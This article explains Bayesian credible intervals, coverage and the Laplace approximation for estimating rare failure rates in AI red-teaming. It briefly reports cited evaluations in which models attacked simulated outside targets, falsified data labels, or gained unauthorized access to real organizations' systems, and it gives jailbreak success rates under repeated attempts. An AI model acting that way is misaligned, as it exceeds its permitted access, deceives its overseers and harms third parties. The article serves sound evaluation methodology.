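# Laplace approximation and MCMC for credible intervals on rare failure rates in AI red-teaming

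## Estimating a rare failure rate from a few attempts

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it misbehaves. A tester or a second AI model sends it prompts meant to draw out something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon, a falsified result or an intrusion into someone else's computer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers traditionally produced examples of weaknesses, but now often also report the share of attacks that succeeded. Readers take that share as a measure of how safe the system is.

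Red-teaming tests of recent models often find no failures or almost none, and a count of zero leaves open how high the true failure rate might be. Bayesian statistics handles this by computing a probability distribution for the unknown rate, called the posterior, and reporting a range that contains most of it, called a credible interval. The Laplace approximation and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) are two general methods for computing such intervals when no formula exists. The Laplace approximation is fast but assumes the posterior is a symmetric bell curve. After a test with few failures, the posterior is far from symmetric because it is concentrated near zero, the lowest possible rate, with a long tail toward higher rates.

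The size of a small failure rate matters at scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that with heavy use, low-probability events eventually become certain. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, ten million comparable requests would produce about a thousand failures.

### Attempts, failures and what the rate is a rate of

An attempt is one try at making a model fail. It is a failure if the model does what the test looks for, such as complying with a harmful request or showing a dangerous capability. A judge, which may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another language model, labels each response as a failure or not. We write n for the number of attempts, k for the number of failures, and p for the failure rate, which is the probability that an attempt drawn from a stated distribution is a failure.

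The distribution must be stated because a model's failure rate can change with the instructions it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the institute edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Both percentages are valid estimates for the same model, but they apply to different instructions, so Astra has no single failure rate.

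Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the observed failure rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this by treating the published success rate as an estimate of a probability that is defined only once the criterion for success, the distribution over harmful goals and the conditions under which the attacker works are specified.

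The rule for counting successes can change the quantity being measured just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting past a model's refusals) with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first, the experimenters had sampled 392 responses to each harmful prompt and kept the most promising one. For the second, they had sampled only one response. The two percentages therefore don't measure the same thing, since a prompt that works 1% of the time on one try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. In commercial testing of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that one kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, in a setting where the model operates a graphical interface without safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed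 on all 200 attempts.

Red-teamers should also state what unit they are counting. Kaur's example is an old disclosure by Anthropic about Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, and responses are what users receive. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate attempt when a skilled attacker adapts each probe to the last reply. A hundred such probes make up one attempt, and a second independent attempt requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

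None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failures. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know to fix the weakness. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding the input does not establish how often the failure occurs.

### Counts at or near zero in published evaluations

The Astra system card describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulator, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of them at severity 3 and none at severity 4, the highest level. In a further test, OpenAI reported that Astra made no attempt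 to get around a second model that had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI did not give the number of trials, so a reader cannot use this zero to put a limit on the rate. The card also reports a zero from a test with planted targets, and OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

A count can also change after publication. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, four of them from a single scenario, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Scanning them revealed a fourth incident, which changed both the numerator and the denominator of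 the failure rate.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and attempts.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared a small open model with a version given extra training to write a security-sensitive line of code safely. Two thousand samples from either version typically contained no failures, which put an upper limit on each version's failure rate but didn't show whether the extra training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to separate the two rates by direct counting.

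### From a count to a posterior

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of failure and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect another. Then the probability of seeing exactly k failures in n attempts is binomial:

P(k | p) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to arrange k failures among n attempts. Read as a function of p, with k and n fixed at what the tester saw, this expression is the likelihood. It is large for failure rates that would make the observed count unsurprising.

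A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability distribution for p before the results are in. The usual choice here is a Beta distribution, whose density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1). The numbers a and b set its shape. Since prior and likelihood are both powers of p and 1 − p, their product is too, and the exponents simply add:

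posterior = Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

That is the whole calculation. Failures go into the first slot and the other attempts go into the second.

Two priors are common defaults. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small language-model evaluations, uses it throughout so that the error bars reflect the benchmark results rather than a strong prior belief. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), has a density that grows without limit as the failure rate p approaches 0 or 1. After a test with no failures, it therefore gives a posterior closer to zero than the uniform prior does.

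Two small datasets will serve as running examples: 0 failures in 100 attempts, and 3 failures in 100 attempts. Take the uniform prior first.

With 0 failures in 100 attempts, the posterior is Beta(1, 101). Its density is highest at p = 0 and decreases as p increases, so it is not bell-shaped. At a failure rate of 1%, the density is about 37% of its maximum, and at 3% it is about 5%. Half of the probability lies below 0.68%.

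With 3 failures in 100 attempts, the posterior is Beta(4, 98). Its density rises from zero to a peak at 3%, then falls more slowly than it rose. The long right tail pulls the mean up to 3.9%. This curve looks something like a bell, but it is visibly lopsided.

An interval summarizes such a curve with two numbers. The equal-tailed 95% credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. For 0 failures in 100 attempts it runs from about 0.025% to 3.6%, and for 3 in 100 from about 1.1% to 8.4%. The second interval extends 5.4 percentage points above the peak at 3% but only 1.9 below it. With no failures, an equal-tailed interval excludes p = 0 and the values just above it, even though the density is greatest there. Testers who have seen no failures usually want an upper bound instead, which is the value that p lies below with 95% probability. For 0 in 100, it is 2.9%.

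| Data | Prior | Posterior | Mean | Equal-tailed 95% interval | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | uniform | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 0.025% to 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 0 in 100 | Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 100.5) | 0.50% | 0.0005% to 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 in 100 | uniform | Beta(4, 98) | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 in 100 | Jeffreys | Beta(3.5, 97.5) | 3.5% | 0.85% to 7.8% | 6.9% |

The choice of prior moves the upper bound by a third when there are no failures and by less than a tenth when there are three. In both cases, the interval describes p given the prior and the data, not coverage, which is how often such intervals contain the true rate over many repeated tests.

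The zero-failure bound is simple enough to work out by hand. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that p exceeds some value u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

which for n = 100 is 2.92%. For large n the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. The classical confidence bound for zero failures has the same form with n in place of n + 1, so the Bayesian and the classical answer nearly coincide. Kaur computes the classical one for typical benchmark sizes: no failures in 520 prompts bounds the rate at 0.57%, and none in 2,100 bounds it at 0.14%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risk of AI agents over long sequences of actions, recalls the old lesson from this arithmetic, that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials. To get the bound down to one in 10,000 a tester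 needs about 30,000 attempts without a single failure. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs, if they were independent, put it at about one in 6,700 for that particular prompt.

### The skew depends on the failures

The lopsidedness of these posteriors follows a simple rule, which comes from looking at the posterior density where p is small. That density is proportional to

p^(k + a − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − k + b − 1)

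When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p). When k, a and b are small next to n, the second exponent is nearly n. The density is then close to

p^(k + a − 1) · e^(−np)

and this is a Gamma distribution with shape k + a and rate n. Put another way, the quantity n·p, the number of failures to expect in another test of the same size, has a Gamma distribution with shape k + a that no longer involves n. To get back to the failure rate one divides by n, which shrinks the horizontal axis and leaves the outline of the curve alone.

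The mean of this Gamma distribution is (k + a)/n and its standard deviation is √(k + a)/n. Its skewness is

2/√(k + a)

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for any symmetric curve, including the Gaussian, and positive for a curve with a long right tail. With the uniform prior, the formula gives a skewness of 2 for no failures and 1 for three failures. The exact Beta posteriors after 100 attempts have skewness 1.94 and 0.93, so the approximation is already decent.

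Since n has dropped out, more attempts do not by themselves make the posterior more symmetric. The posterior after no failures in 1,000 attempts has almost exactly the same shape as the posterior after no failures in 100, but is a tenth as wide. Of the real counts above, Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 give a skewness of about 0.76, while Apollo's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs give about 0.47, even though Anthropic reviewed fourteen times as many runs. Both figures treat the runs as independent, which is doubtful for Anthropic's six. A tester needs about 100 failures to bring the skewness down to 0.2, which takes about 100,000 attempts at a true rate of one in 1,000.

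*First time seeing a rare event*, a short note by the statistician John D. Cook, uses the Jeffreys prior to get a 95% interval of roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N for the failure rate when the first failure occurs on the Nth attempt. The Gamma form also explains this interval, because for any large N its endpoints are approximately the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a Gamma distribution with shape 1.5, divided by N. The interval narrows in proportion to 1/N, much faster than the 1/√N rate in opinion polls where both answers are common.

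Polling-style formulas work poorly when failures are rare and attempts are few. They add and subtract a multiple of the estimated standard error, which is zero when no failures are observed. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes that these formulas can produce intervals that have zero width or extend outside the range from 0 to 1, and it recommends Bayesian intervals for evaluating language models.

### Exact quantiles as a yardstick

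The Laplace approximation replaces a posterior with the Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. MCMC produces a long sequence of dependent random draws whose distribution converges to the posterior, and the analyst takes the ends of the interval from the percentiles of those draws.

Estimating a single failure rate with a Beta prior requires neither the Laplace approximation nor MCMC. The ends of the credible interval are quantiles of a Beta distribution, which ordinary statistical software and spreadsheets compute almost instantly to many decimal places. The Laplace approximation would add avoidable error, and MCMC would add random noise and take longer to reach the same answer. Only the computation is exact, though, and a badly chosen prior or a judge that mislabels responses distorts this interval as it would any other.

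The choice between the two methods matters when the model has more structure. A red team may use twelve attack methods, each with its own failure rate, and want to estimate both the rates and the spread between them, which calls for a hierarchical model. Or it may want to know how the failure rate changes with the length of a conversation. The posterior then covers many unknown quantities, and usually no formula exists for its quantiles. Many of the groups in such a model will still have counts like 0 in 100 or 3 in 100, which produce the same lopsided shapes. The two running examples are therefore a fair first test of either method, since the correct intervals are known to be 0.025% to 3.6% for 0 in 100 and 1.1% to 8.4% for 3 in 100.

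## What 95% coverage means for a credible interval near zero

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, given one dataset and one prior. Readers of a safety report often also want assurance that testers who use this method get the right answer about 95% of the time. Credible intervals can meet that standard on average over failure rates drawn from the prior, but fall far short of it for a particular true rate, especially when failures are rare.

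### Fixed-rate and average coverage

Take one true failure rate p and imagine many testers who each make n attempts, with n chosen in advance, and report an interval. Fixed-rate coverage is the share of those intervals that contain p. Computing it takes no simulation, because a test can end in only n + 1 ways, from 0 failures to n, and each count leads to one interval that either contains p or doesn't. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, write the coverage as a sum of binomial probabilities:

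coverage(p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), over every k whose interval contains p

As p increases, it crosses the ends of these intervals one at a time, and each crossing adds a whole term to the coverage sum or removes one. A plot of coverage against p therefore has a sawtooth shape. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) points out that every method produces this shape unless it adds a random number to the count.

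Average coverage lets the true rate vary as well. Imagine that each tester faces a different model, whose failure rate comes from some distribution, and ask what share of all the intervals contain the rate they were meant to catch. If that distribution is the prior used in the analysis, the answer is exactly 95%. The proof is short. Write π(p) for the prior density, π(p | k) for the posterior density and P(k) for the overall probability of seeing k failures. Average coverage is

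∫ coverage(p) · π(p) dp = Σ ∫ P(k | p) · π(p) dp

where the sum runs over all k and each integral covers only the values of p inside the interval for that k. By Bayes' theorem, P(k | p) · π(p) equals P(k) · π(p | k). The integral of π(p | k) over the interval is 0.95, because that is how the analyst chose the interval. What remains is Σ P(k) · 0.95, and since the P(k) add up to 1, the total is 0.95.

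Averaged over the prior, a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage for any n, any proper prior and any rule for picking 95% of the posterior. This does not guarantee 95% coverage at any single p, because low coverage at some rates can offset high coverage at others. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) states that Bayesian intervals are not designed to have any particular coverage probability, though they can have good coverage in practice.

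The 95% average also depends on how the prior weights different failure rates. Under a uniform prior, all 101 possible failure counts in a test of 100 attempts are equally likely, so only one test in 101 would end without a failure. A red team that attacks a well-defended model sees no failures in most tests. The 95% average therefore comes almost entirely from models that fail far more often than the one being tested.

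### One hundred attempts with a uniform prior

With 100 attempts and a uniform prior, the equal-tailed 95% intervals for the lowest counts are:

- 0 failures: 0.025% to 3.6%
- 1 failure: 0.24% to 5.4%
- 2 failures: 0.62% to 7.0%
- 3 failures: 1.1% to 8.4%

Suppose the true rate is 1%. The first three intervals contain it, the fourth starts just above it, and the later ones start higher. Coverage is therefore the probability of 0, 1 or 2 failures, which is 36.6% + 37.0% + 18.5%, or about 92%. At a true rate of 0.1%, only the zero-failure interval contains the true rate, so coverage is the probability of no failures, about 90%. The lowest value in any of the intervals is 0.025%, so at a true rate of 0.01% every tester in the imagined series reports an interval that misses it.

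The last column of the table below gives the coverage of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, a classical method with guaranteed coverage.

| True rate p | Tests with no failures | Counts whose uniform-prior interval contains p | Coverage, uniform prior | Coverage, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | none | 0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 0 | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.24% | 78.6% | 0 | 78.6% | 97.6% |
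| 0.5% | 60.6% | 0 and 1 | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 0 to 2 | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 0 to 6 | 96.9% | 98.9% |

The intervals never cover true rates below 0.025%, but this barely lowers average coverage under a uniform prior, which gives those rates a total weight of one in 4,000. If true rates were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 100,000 to one in ten, 35% of models would have rates below 0.025%, and average coverage could not exceed 65%.

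When the true failure rate is below 3.6%, any interval that misses it lies wholly above it, because no interval ends below 3.6%. The tester then overstates the failure rate, which is the safer mistake for someone deciding whether to release a model. The mistake still matters to anyone who reads the lower end as evidence that the model fails at least once in 4,000 attempts. A test with no failures provides no such evidence. The lower end is positive only because an equal-tailed interval always cuts 2.5% of the posterior from the left.

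Larger tests do not fix the poor coverage near zero. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, cite a 1966 theorem by Hartigan under which the coverage of a credible interval approaches its stated level as the number of attempts n grows, with an error smaller than some constant divided by n. But the theorem assumes that the true failure rate p stays fixed as n increases. With rare failures, the relevant quantity is the expected number of failures, n·p, which can be small even in a very large test. For any large n, coverage is zero at all rates below about 0.025/n and dips to about 79% just below 0.24/n. Increasing the test from 100 to 10,000 attempts moves both thresholds a hundred times closer to zero, but coverage still falls just as low.

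One remedy is to set the lower end to zero whenever k = 0. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) does this for the Jeffreys interval because a quantile of a Beta distribution is always greater than zero. For 0 in 100 under the uniform prior, the interval becomes 0 to 3.6%, and coverage at a true rate of 0.01% rises from 0 to 99%. The dip at 0.24% remains because it comes from the lower end of the interval for one failure.

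The other remedy is to report only an upper bound for every failure count. Coverage is then 100% for every true rate below the zero-failure bound, because higher counts give higher bounds. Sosa and colleagues show that, under the uniform prior, the bound after a test with no failures is also the top of the shortest 95% interval, because the posterior density falls steadily from p = 0.

### Upper bounds after zero failures

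The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, uses no prior and is designed to guarantee coverage. Its 95% upper bound after k failures is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. The true rate can exceed this bound only if the observed count is in the lowest 5% of the distribution for that rate. This happens in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate is, so coverage is always at least 95%.

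With no failures in n trials, the classical one-sided 95% upper bound is close to 3.0/n for large n, which is the rule of three. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/n.

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is a quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which counts one more successful defence. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed.

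The Jeffreys prior leads somewhere else. After zero failures, n·p has approximately a Gamma distribution with shape 1/2, and its 95% point is 1.92.

| Method | 95% upper bound after zero failures, large n | Bound for 0 in 100 | Coverage when p is just above that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 3.0/n | 2.95% | 95.0% |
| Uniform prior | 3.0/n | 2.92% | 94.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92/n | 1.90% | 85.3% |

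The last column follows from the probability that a test finds no failures. When p is just above the zero-failure bound, the bound misses p exactly when the test finds no failures, which happens with probability close to e^(−np). For the Jeffreys bound that is e^(−1.92), or 14.7%, so coverage is about 85%. If a model fails on 2% of attempts, about 13% of tests of 100 attempts would find no failures, and each of those testers would report a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.9%.

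This error is in the dangerous direction but small, since 1.9% is close to 2%. At much higher true rates, clean tests are too rare to matter. A reader who wants a guarantee can treat the Jeffreys bound after a clean test as an 85% confidence bound. For the 520 clean prompts in Kaur's example, the Jeffreys bound would be 0.37%, compared with 0.57% from Clopper-Pearson.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that none of the other popular frequentist methods leads to the rule of three, and that among the common default priors only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with it. They count this in favour of the uniform prior. They also point out that the 3 is an upper limit on the expected number of failures in a future test of the same size, and that it is often misused as a limit on the actual number, which varies around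 the expected number. Under a uniform prior and for large n, the chance of exactly j failures in the next n attempts after a clean test is 1/2^(j + 1). The probability of three or fewer failures is therefore 93.75%, and the limit must be four to pass 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose. For a developer who has seen no failures in 10,000 test attempts and expects 10,000 similar requests tomorrow, the relevant limit on tomorrow's failures is four.

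### How much the prior decides when k = 0

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no default prior is "noninformative" when the count is zero. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent lists 167 patients with no reactions. The uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.1%. Both priors belong to the family Beta(a, a), and the bound approaches zero as a does. At a = 0, another traditional default, the posterior after observing no reactions is not a probability distribution.

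Winkler and colleagues add that all these priors are implausible because each is symmetric and so gives a 50% chance that more than half of patients will have a serious reaction. They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new agent, they use a prior mean of 0.15%, which is the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these values and carries as much weight as 28 earlier patients. After the 167 cases without a serious reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

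Winkler and colleagues also object to using upper bounds as a form of caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. It was just under 2% with the rule-of-three upper bound for that rate, and 5.3% with the posterior mean under a prior based on expert advice. The "conservative" input therefore made the illness look about three times less likely. A team that uses an upper bound for its monitor's false-alarm rate can likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm is real. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should pass on the whole posterior rather than a worst case.

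Their contrast-agent prior, however, shows how an informative prior can reduce coverage at a fixed rate. Suppose the new agent is exactly as risky as the old one, at 0.15%. The chance of no reactions in 167 patients is then 78%, and in that case the analyst reports an upper bound of 0.11%, below the true rate. Coverage at the prior's mean is only 22%. Average coverage under this prior is still 95%, because about two-thirds of its weight lies below one in a million. Someone who specifies a mean and a 95th percentile may not have intended to put so much weight there. When a test finds nothing, the result depends on the part of the prior closest to zero, which people can least check against experience.

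Cousins and colleagues argue that coverage should be guaranteed at every true rate, because the true rate is one unknown number and averaging over other values it might have had is usually inappropriate. By convention, physicists call something a confidence interval only if its coverage never falls below the stated level. When that standard applies, Cousins and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for central intervals, though they acknowledge that it overcovers severely in small tests. Every Clopper-Pearson figure in the table for 100 attempts is above 97%. The particle-physics comparison of 2021 applies a weaker criterion, rejecting any method whose 68% intervals have zero coverage at some combination of p and n. This rules out equal-tailed intervals that start above zero after a test with no failures.

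*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) offers a compromise by adjusting the Clopper-Pearson interval until its average coverage under a chosen prior is 95%. For rates believed to lie near zero, this gave shorter intervals and better coverage than the Jeffreys prior, but coverage may be poor if the belief is wrong. Hofer and Held scored eleven methods on width plus a penalty for misses. The uniform prior and the Wilson interval, an approximate method, did best when all true rates were weighted equally, while the Jeffreys prior did best when rates near 0 and 1 had more weight. The second set of weights is the Jeffreys prior itself, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of weights.

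Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows both views. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that a company can set its Bayesian success criteria to control classical error rates or, if the agency agrees, use measures averaged over a prior. In either case, the company should specify its prior beforehand and justify the prior's influence on the results, according to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

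The argument for fixed-rate coverage is stronger for a published claim that a particular model rarely fails. Readers may not share the developer's prior, and the developer has an interest in a low number. Evidence from earlier tests also transfers poorly. Changing only the instructions lowered the attack rate of GPT-6 Astra from 12% to 0.4%. An informative prior is better suited to internal use by a team that must decide where to direct its next thousand attempts and can revise the prior when it turns out wrong.

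### Width relative to the rate

An interval can have excellent coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, McGrath and Burke (2024) propose judging an interval's margin of error, half its width, as a fraction of the rate p. A margin of 5 percentage points may be tolerable when p is around 10% but is useless when p is around 0.1%. They recommend a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5.

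A test of 100 attempts at a true rate of 1% falls far short of that. McGrath and Burke calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval then has 98.2% coverage and an average margin 2.6 times the true rate. The Wilson interval needs about 2,600 attempts at a rate of 1%, and 26,000 at 0.1%, for its relative margin to stay within 0.5 and its coverage to stay within one percentage point of 95% as the sample grows. Clopper-Pearson needs about four times as many because its coverage keeps rising above 96%.

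These figures depend mainly on the number of failures, k. The relative margin is roughly 1.96/√k, so a margin of half the rate takes about 15 failures and a margin of a tenth takes nearly 400. Two of McGrath and Burke's examples show how little the number of trials matters by itself. Eight Covid cases among 21,720 vaccinated people give a relative margin of 0.69, while 23 accidents in 21.6 million aircraft departures, a thousand times as many trials, give 0.40.

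A red team that observes no failures has no estimate to compare the margin with, and it may not need one. McGrath and Burke accept a wide interval when the only question is whether p is below some threshold, such as 10%. A wide interval is a problem when the team wants to know whether the model fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 100,000, or whether a new version fails less often than the old one.

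### What better sampling cannot change

All the coverage figures here come from exact calculations. A billion independent draws from Beta(1, 101) would reproduce the interval's lower end of 0.025% to several digits, and a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fall below it. At best, MCMC gives the interval that the prior and the choice of tails imply. If that interval has poor coverage at the true rate, the analyst has to change the prior or the type of interval, for example to an upper bound.

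Fixed-rate coverage can therefore mislead as a test of computation. An inaccurate approximation that puts the lower end of the interval below zero will contain a true rate of 0.01% that the exact interval misses, so it will seem better than the exact interval. The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the interval's ends with exact quantiles, if they exist. Otherwise, the analyst can check average coverage by drawing many failure rates from the prior, simulating a test at each, computing the intervals and counting how many contain the rate used to simulate the test. If the share is clearly different from 95%, and the simulation matches the model, the computation is wrong.

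## The Laplace approximation on the failure-rate scale

The Laplace approximation replaces a posterior with a Gaussian centered at the posterior's highest point, which a computer can usually find even when the quantiles have no formula. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2025), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, trace the idea to a 1774 paper in which Laplace approximated difficult integrals, and attribute the method's popularity to its ease of use and speed. The analyst needs an optimizer and a second derivative, but not the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. For a single failure rate, comparing the approximation with the exact Beta quantiles shows how much accuracy it loses.

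### Building the Gaussian

Start with the logarithm of the posterior density. Under a uniform prior, with k failures in n attempts, it is

L(p) = k · log p + (n − k) · log(1 − p)

plus a constant that does not matter. The slope of this curve is k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), which equals zero at p̂ = k/n. The peak of the posterior is therefore the observed failure rate.

Next, expand L around the peak as a Taylor series:

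L(p) = L(p̂) + L′(p̂)(p − p̂) + ½ L″(p̂)(p − p̂)² + ⅙ L‴(p̂)(p − p̂)³ + …

The slope L′(p̂) is zero, so the linear term disappears. The Laplace approximation keeps the quadratic term and drops everything after it. Taking the exponential to get back from the log density to the density leaves a curve proportional to

exp(−(p − p̂)² / 2s²), where s² = −1/L″(p̂)

This is a Gaussian with mean p̂ and standard deviation s. A sharply curved peak has a large second derivative and so gives a narrow Gaussian. For the failure rate,

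L″(p̂) = −k/p̂² − (n − k)/(1 − p̂)² = −n³/(k(n − k))

and the 95% interval is

k/n ± 1.96 · √(k(n − k)/n³)

This is the Wald interval, the margin-of-error formula taught in introductory statistics courses and usually written p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Applying it to a failure rate amounts to using a Laplace approximation with a uniform prior.

For 3 failures in 100 attempts, the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1.7% and a 95% interval from −0.3% to 6.3%. The exact interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Both ends of the approximate interval are too low, and the lower end is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. The exact posterior has 11% of its probability above 6.3%, compared with 2.5% for the Gaussian.

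The Laplace approximation works well for one of the UK AI Security Institute's two tests of GPT-6 Astra and badly for the other, although the sample sizes are almost the same. For 60 attacks in 499 samples, the Laplace interval is 9.2% to 14.9% and the exact one is 9.5% to 15.2%, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points at each end. For 2 attacks in 500, the Laplace interval is −0.15% to 0.95% and the exact one is 0.12% to 1.43%, so the Laplace upper end is a third too low.

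### Three premises, tested near zero

The derivation assumed that the posterior peaks strictly between 0 and 1, that its slope is zero at the peak, and that the terms after the quadratic one are small. With a uniform prior, at least one failure, and at least one attempt that did not fail, the peak is at k/n and the first two assumptions hold. It remains to check whether the third-order term is small.

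Measure the distance from the peak in standard deviations and call it z. When failures are rare, s is close to √k/n, and the expansion becomes

L(p) − L(p̂) ≈ −z²/2 + z³/(3√k) − …

The ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term has size 2z/(3√k), which does not depend on the number of attempts. At the ends of a 95% interval, where z is 1.96, the ratio is 75% for three failures and 13% for a hundred. It takes about 170 failures to bring it down to 10%.

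Both ends of the interval for 3 in 100 were too low because of the sign of the cubic term. The term is positive to the right of the peak, so the true density falls more slowly than the Gaussian there, and negative to the left, where the true density falls faster.

Adding more Taylor terms does not always improve the approximation. Because log p goes to minus infinity at p = 0, its expansion around the peak at k/n converges only within a distance k/n of the peak. With three failures or fewer, except in very small tests, the ends of the 95% interval are more than k/n from the peak, so the lower end is negative.

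At higher confidence levels, the Laplace interval extends below zero for larger failure counts. At 99%, its lower end is negative for any count up to six. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a language model at two temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The tests produced no harmful samples at one setting and four at the other. The paper uses 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals and notes as a limitation that their lower bound is often zero when the true probability is small. For the four harmful samples, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is positive, at about 0.67/n, while a 99% Laplace interval would give no useful lower bound.

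### When there are no failures

With k = 0 and a uniform prior, the log posterior is n · log(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0, the edge of the range, where its slope is −n instead of zero. Two of the three premises therefore fail, and the method gives two contradictory answers.

Putting k = 0 into the Wald formula gives a standard deviation of zero, so the interval is the single point 0%, even though the test has not proved that the model never fails.

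An analyst who computes the curvature directly instead gets a standard deviation of 1/√n, because the second derivative of n · log(1 − p) at p = 0 is −n. For 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 10% and the Gaussian's 95% upper bound is 16.4%, compared with an exact bound of 2.9%.

The two answers differ because the curvature contains the term k/p². At the peak, where p = k/n, this term equals n²/k, which grows without limit as k shrinks toward zero. When k is exactly zero, the log posterior has no such term to begin with. The analyst gets one answer if the software substitutes k = 0 into the finished formula, and the other if it sets k = 0 in the log posterior before differentiating.

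The expansion around zero shows what went wrong with the curvature:

n · log(1 − p) = −np − np²/2 − …

At a failure rate of 3% and n = 100, the linear term is −3 and the quadratic term is −0.045. The Laplace approximation treats the linear term as zero and keeps the quadratic one, so it discards nearly all the test's information about p.

The Gaussian bound's relative error grows with the number of attempts, because the exact bound shrinks like 3/n while the Gaussian bound shrinks like 1.64/√n. After 100 attempts with no failures, the Gaussian bound is between five and six times too high, and after 10,000 it is 55 times too high.

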